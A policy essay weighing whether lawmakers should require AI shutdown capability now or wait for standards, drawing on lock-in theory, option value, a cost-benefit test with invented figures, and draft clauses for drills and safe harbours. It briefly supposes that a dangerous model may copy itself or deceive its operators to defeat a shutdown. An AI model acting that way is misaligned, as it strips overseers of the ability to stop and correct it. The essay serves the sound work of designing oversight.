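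Legislators could do damage by prescribing a specific device. Companies and researchers are already offering very different ones. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account and block the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". The MuleSoft product acts on agents in a customer's business and could not stop a training run. The chips could stop one, but somebody would have to manufacture and install them first. A statute that named either would leave out much of what a developer has to stop.

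### Thierer's false baseline

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies would all meet the government's minimum "as opposed to competing on safety". This can happen when a rule is specific and customers cannot see which companies exceed it. A developer that could stop its model in five minutes might let that time grow to 30 minutes if the law allowed 30 and nobody published how long each company took.

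However, the objection counts against a shutdown duty only if companies are already competing on shutdown. None of the three leading American developers appears to have published a stopping time, so there is little visible competition to lose. Seat-belt reminders also provide some evidence against Thierer's objection. The legal minimum stayed at a few seconds for decades, yet by 2022 most new cars had warnings lasting at least 90 seconds. This improvement took a long time, though, and it does not show that the weak minimum was harmless.

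Lieu compares his bill to crash testing, which suggests an answer to Thierer. Cars sold in the United States must meet a federal minimum, but since the late 1970s NHTSA has also published crash-test results so that buyers can compare models. The early published tests were run at 35 miles an hour, while the legally required test was run at 30, so a manufacturer could gain from exceeding the minimum. An AI regulator could similarly publish each developer's measured stopping time. Lieu's bill does not currently include an equivalent test or rating.

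Thierer also blames strict approval rules for America's weakness in commercial drones, and warns that American law does not bind Chinese developers. The drone comparison is poor because drone operators needed permission before they could fly, whereas a developer under a shutdown duty could release a model without asking anyone. The point about China matters more for the government's power to order a shutdown, since foreign customers may avoid a supplier whose models the US government can shut down.

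Reason also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which would have given the government a similar power. Legislators abandoned it partly because they feared concentrating control in the government. Kennedy shares this concern and would leave the switch with the companies. Congress could therefore require the shutdown capability now and take longer to decide who may order its use. The case for waiting is much stronger for that decision, because a badly designed power to order shutdowns can do harm even if every switch works.

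### Effort spent on a switch that does not help

Engineers who build a kill switch have less time for other work. Rai (2026) reports in *AI could cause a billion deaths, safety concerns 'not a hoax'* that Bill Gates has said a kill switch would not be enough and that companies need to monitor advanced models and record what they do. Gates is more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. The July intrusion supports his call for monitoring.

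Monitoring and shutdown are useful mainly in combination. An alarm does little good if the company needs a day to find every instance. Much of the work also has other uses. A list of running instances helps in an ordinary outage, and a list of an agent's credentials helps when a criminal steals one. Effort is more likely to be wasted on special devices, such as chips that need a licence to run, or on automatic triggers that would mostly produce false alarms. Gates accepts that safeguards should be mandatory and expects them to add some cost without dramatically slowing the industry.

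### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have invested so much in the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The International AI Safety Report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, describes the same dilemma. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities improve suddenly.

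Customers are becoming more dependent on the AI models that a shutdown would turn off. Developers replace their models every few months and could redesign the shutdown controls at the same time, but a hospital that reorganises its work around a model cannot give it up so easily, and neither can a small company with no alternative supplier. Each year of waiting probably makes a real shutdown more harmful, even if the controls improve. That is a reason to require fallback arrangements early, whether or not the rest of the shutdown duty waits for standards.

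Collingridge thought that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer decisions they can easily correct, and should keep looking for signs that they were wrong. He did not conclude that regulators should always act early. On his view, the design of an early law, including how easily it can be amended, matters as much as its timing.

### How lock-in happens

The economist Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper how an inferior technology can win. Suppose there are two shutdown designs, A and B, and each becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because engineers learn it and suppliers support it. Half the companies value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a design's value. At first each company picks its favourite. But once A leads by more than 20 adopters, it is worth more than B even to companies that originally favoured B, so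 every later company chooses A. Which design gets that lead may depend only on which companies happened to choose first.

A law that named A would give it the lead immediately. But the same thing can happen without a law, for instance if the largest cloud company offers its customers one kind of shutdown control and everyone builds around it. Legislators who wait may therefore not have a free choice later, because a supplier may already have made the choice with its own interests in mind.

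In a 1985 article that became the most famous account of lock-in, Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard layout survived because typists and machines had to match, each new user made it cheaper for the next, and retraining typists was expensive. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor, and that some of it came from tests involving Dvorak himself. If QWERTY was about as good as its rival, its survival did little harm. Legislators should likewise ask whether any alternative that an early shutdown rule would keep out is actually better.

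David's conditions help to show which parts of a shutdown duty risk lock-in. A duty to refuse new requests carries little risk, because engineers need only days to rewrite the script that closes gateways, so a poor early version should not last. The commands that pass between a developer and four cloud companies would be harder to change, because they have to match. A duty to install a particular chip carries the greatest risk, because a data centre keeps chips for years and nobody can add a missing circuit.

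In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agree that early technical and policy choices can create lasting path dependence, meaning that past choices limit later ones. Unlike Paul, they take this as a reason for developers and policymakers to consider safety while the choices are still open. They do not endorse or oppose any particular bill, so neither side can cite them as supporting its position on the shutdown duty itself.

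### What waiting is worth

Keeping an option open is valuable when it lets someone learn before making a choice that is hard to reverse. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this idea to environmental policy in 1974. A government unsure whether to flood a valley for a dam should give some weight to waiting, because it can build the dam later but cannot restore the valley.

Suppose two shutdown devices look equally promising, but only one will work. If a legislature mandates the wrong one, replacing it will cost $1 billion. Waiting a year would reveal the right one but expose the public to an expected loss of $0.1 billion. Choosing now carries a 50% chance of the $1 billion cost, or an expected cost of $0.5 billion, so the legislature should wait. Now suppose the law requires only that shutdown work and lets companies choose the device, and a company that chooses wrongly can switch for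 a total of $0.1 billion. The expected cost of acting now falls to $0.05 billion, which is less than the expected loss from waiting, so the legislature should act.

The calculation assumes that legislators will learn something by waiting, which is doubtful unless companies run shutdown drills and report the results. Legislators most need to know how long a full stop takes, what goes wrong and which instances restart. Companies learn this from drills, but they have little reason to publish it. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in important areas of the AI industry and recommended policies that generate evidence.

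One legislature can also learn from another. If California required drills in 2027, Congress would have a good reason to wait a year for the results. If Congress and California each waited for the other, neither would learn anything. Developers would probably build one system to meet the strictest state's requirements, but incompatible state requirements could make the eventual national standard more expensive.

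### A simple test

A legislature choosing between a duty now and the same duty after a standard appears could compare two sums. It should act now if

p·L·e·T > C + q·K

On the left, p is the chance of a serious incident in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the duty would avert, and T is the number of years of waiting avoided. On the right, C is the added cost of acting early, q is the chance of lock-in, and K is what lock-in would cost.

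If p = 0.5%, L = $100 billion, e = 0.2 and T = 3, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. The duty averts a fifth of that, or $0.1 billion a year, so the left side is $0.30 billion over three years. With C = $0.1 billion, q = 0.3 and K = $0.5 billion, the right side is $0.25 billion, so the legislature should act. If the duty would avert only a tenth of the loss, the left side falls to $0.15 billion and the legislature should wait. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

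| Quantity | Invented value | Value at which the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| p, yearly chance of the incident | 0.5% | 0.42% |
| L, loss | $100 billion | $83 billion |
| e, share of loss averted | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| T, years of waiting avoided | 3 | 2.5 |
| C, added cost of acting early | $0.1 billion | $0.15 billion |
| q, chance of lock-in | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| K, cost of lock-in | $0.5 billion | $0.67 billion |

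A modest change in any row reverses the answer, so the test is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for deciding when to legislate. Thierer and Lieu could accept the same p and L and still reach opposite conclusions because they differ over e.

Suppose staff notice half of all serious incidents in time, can stop the model in 80% of those cases, and prevent half the loss by stopping it. Then e is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, the value used above. But this credits the law with every shutdown, including those companies would have managed without it. If companies could stop the model in 60% of those cases without a law, the law adds only 20 percentage points. Its e is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the left side falls to $0.075 billion.

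Clark's remark that most companies already have a switch seems to count against the duty, but a duty to maintain and test an existing switch should also cost less and carry less risk of lock-in. If C were $0.02 billion and q were 5%, the right side would be $0.045 billion, and acting now would again be the better choice. The calculation tends to favour a modest duty over an ambitious one, as long as the modest duty improves on what companies would do anyway.

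T is easy to overstate because it should be measured between the dates on which protection would begin under each option, rather than the dates on which laws pass. The European Union passed its stop rule in 2024, but companies need not comply before December 2027. If the standard had come first and the law had followed in 2027, the public might have had the same protection on the same date.

Using a single loss is another simplification. A switch is less likely to work in a catastrophe, since a model able to do that much damage may also be able to copy itself or deceive its operators. The success rate of an ordinary shutdown therefore should not be applied to the worst imaginable loss. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. Over three years, this adds $0.6 billion to the left side at e = 0.2, apparently enough to settle the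 matter, but only $0.06 billion if the duty averts just 2% of the loss.

The test also leaves out several things that could matter:

- Waiting may produce a better rule, and an early duty may produce the evidence for one.
- The yearly chance of an incident may rise as models improve.
- Officials may order shutdowns by mistake or for political reasons.
- Some losses, such as deaths, are hard to express in dollars, and the people who suffer them are mostly not the people who pay for the switch.

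### Writing a minimum that can change

Drafters can lower both q and K by making the rule easy to correct. Each method below has a weakness. The sample clauses are only sketches and assume that the Act defines "developer", "covered model" and "agency" elsewhere.

The simplest approach is to put a functional duty in the statute and add the measurements later. Most of the American bills impose the duty but lack a reliable way to add the measurements, and in the meantime each company can decide for itself what counts as a fast enough shutdown. The law on railway couplers dealt with this by giving the industry a deadline to choose the measurements and having a regulator choose them if the industry failed.

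> A developer shall maintain the ability to stop every running instance of a covered model that it controls, including instances in training. If no suitable technical standard exists 18 months after enactment, the agency shall set the maximum stopping time by rule.

Drills would supply the figures that a standards committee needs, and they are useful even before anyone has set a limit. But companies may rehearse an easy case, such as a shutdown on a quiet night with one cloud provider. Under the US House of Representatives bill, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. That protects details an attacker could exploit, but it could also keep the results from the engineers writing the standard. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the stopping time and keep the faults confidential.

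> At least twice a year, a developer shall run a timed drill using the controls it would use in an emergency. Within 30 days, it shall publish how long it took to stop the last instance and confidentially report every fault to the agency.

Yearly updates let an agency respond to new models without going back to the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace a metric, for example if the cost of training stops being a good guide to danger. But an American agency often needs more than a year to propose a rule, consider comments and finish it, so a duty to update the rule yearly may lead to missed deadlines or trivial changes. It also gives lobbyists an annual chance to weaken the rule. The 2025 committee version of SB 53 sensibly kept the old definition of a covered developer in force until the Attorney General adopted a new one.

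> The agency shall review each limit under this Act every year and may amend it by rule. The existing limit remains in force until the amendment takes effect.

A safe harbour gives companies certainty and leaves them free to use another method. Thierer's objection is strongest here, because companies will treat the protected standard as the target. If their own engineers dominate the committee, the target may be low. The protected edition may also become outdated, like the 1991 reactor standard that American rules still incorporate. Legislators can reduce both problems by making the protection depend on results as well as paperwork.

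> A developer that follows a standard on the agency's current list and has passed a drill in the past six months has a presumption of compliance. The agency may rebut it with evidence that the developer could not stop a covered model.

Phased deadlines make sense when some parts of a shutdown duty are ready before others. A law could first require companies to refuse new requests, and later to stop every instance across all clouds. The 2025 committee version of SB 53 similarly delayed outside audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business. But the easiest part to require is not always the part that prevents the most harm. Closing the gateways to new requests does not stop a model that is acting inside the company. Legislators may also postpone the later phases, as the European Union did with all its high-risk rules.

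> A developer shall be able to refuse all new requests to a covered model within six months of enactment, and to stop every instance it controls within 18 months.

Review and expiry dates force legislators or officials to look at a rule again. A review is weaker because Congress can ignore the resulting report, but an expiry date can end a useful rule when legislators are busy or deadlocked. S. 2938, a Senate bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A similar expiry date on a shutdown duty might tempt companies to put off expensive work in the duty's last year or two.

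Letting only the prescriptive details expire would be safer. The eight-second limit on seat-belt buzzers stayed in American law for 38 years; with an expiry date, someone would have had to defend it much sooner.

> Any rule that requires a particular device or method expires three years after it takes effect unless the agency renews it. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability does not expire.
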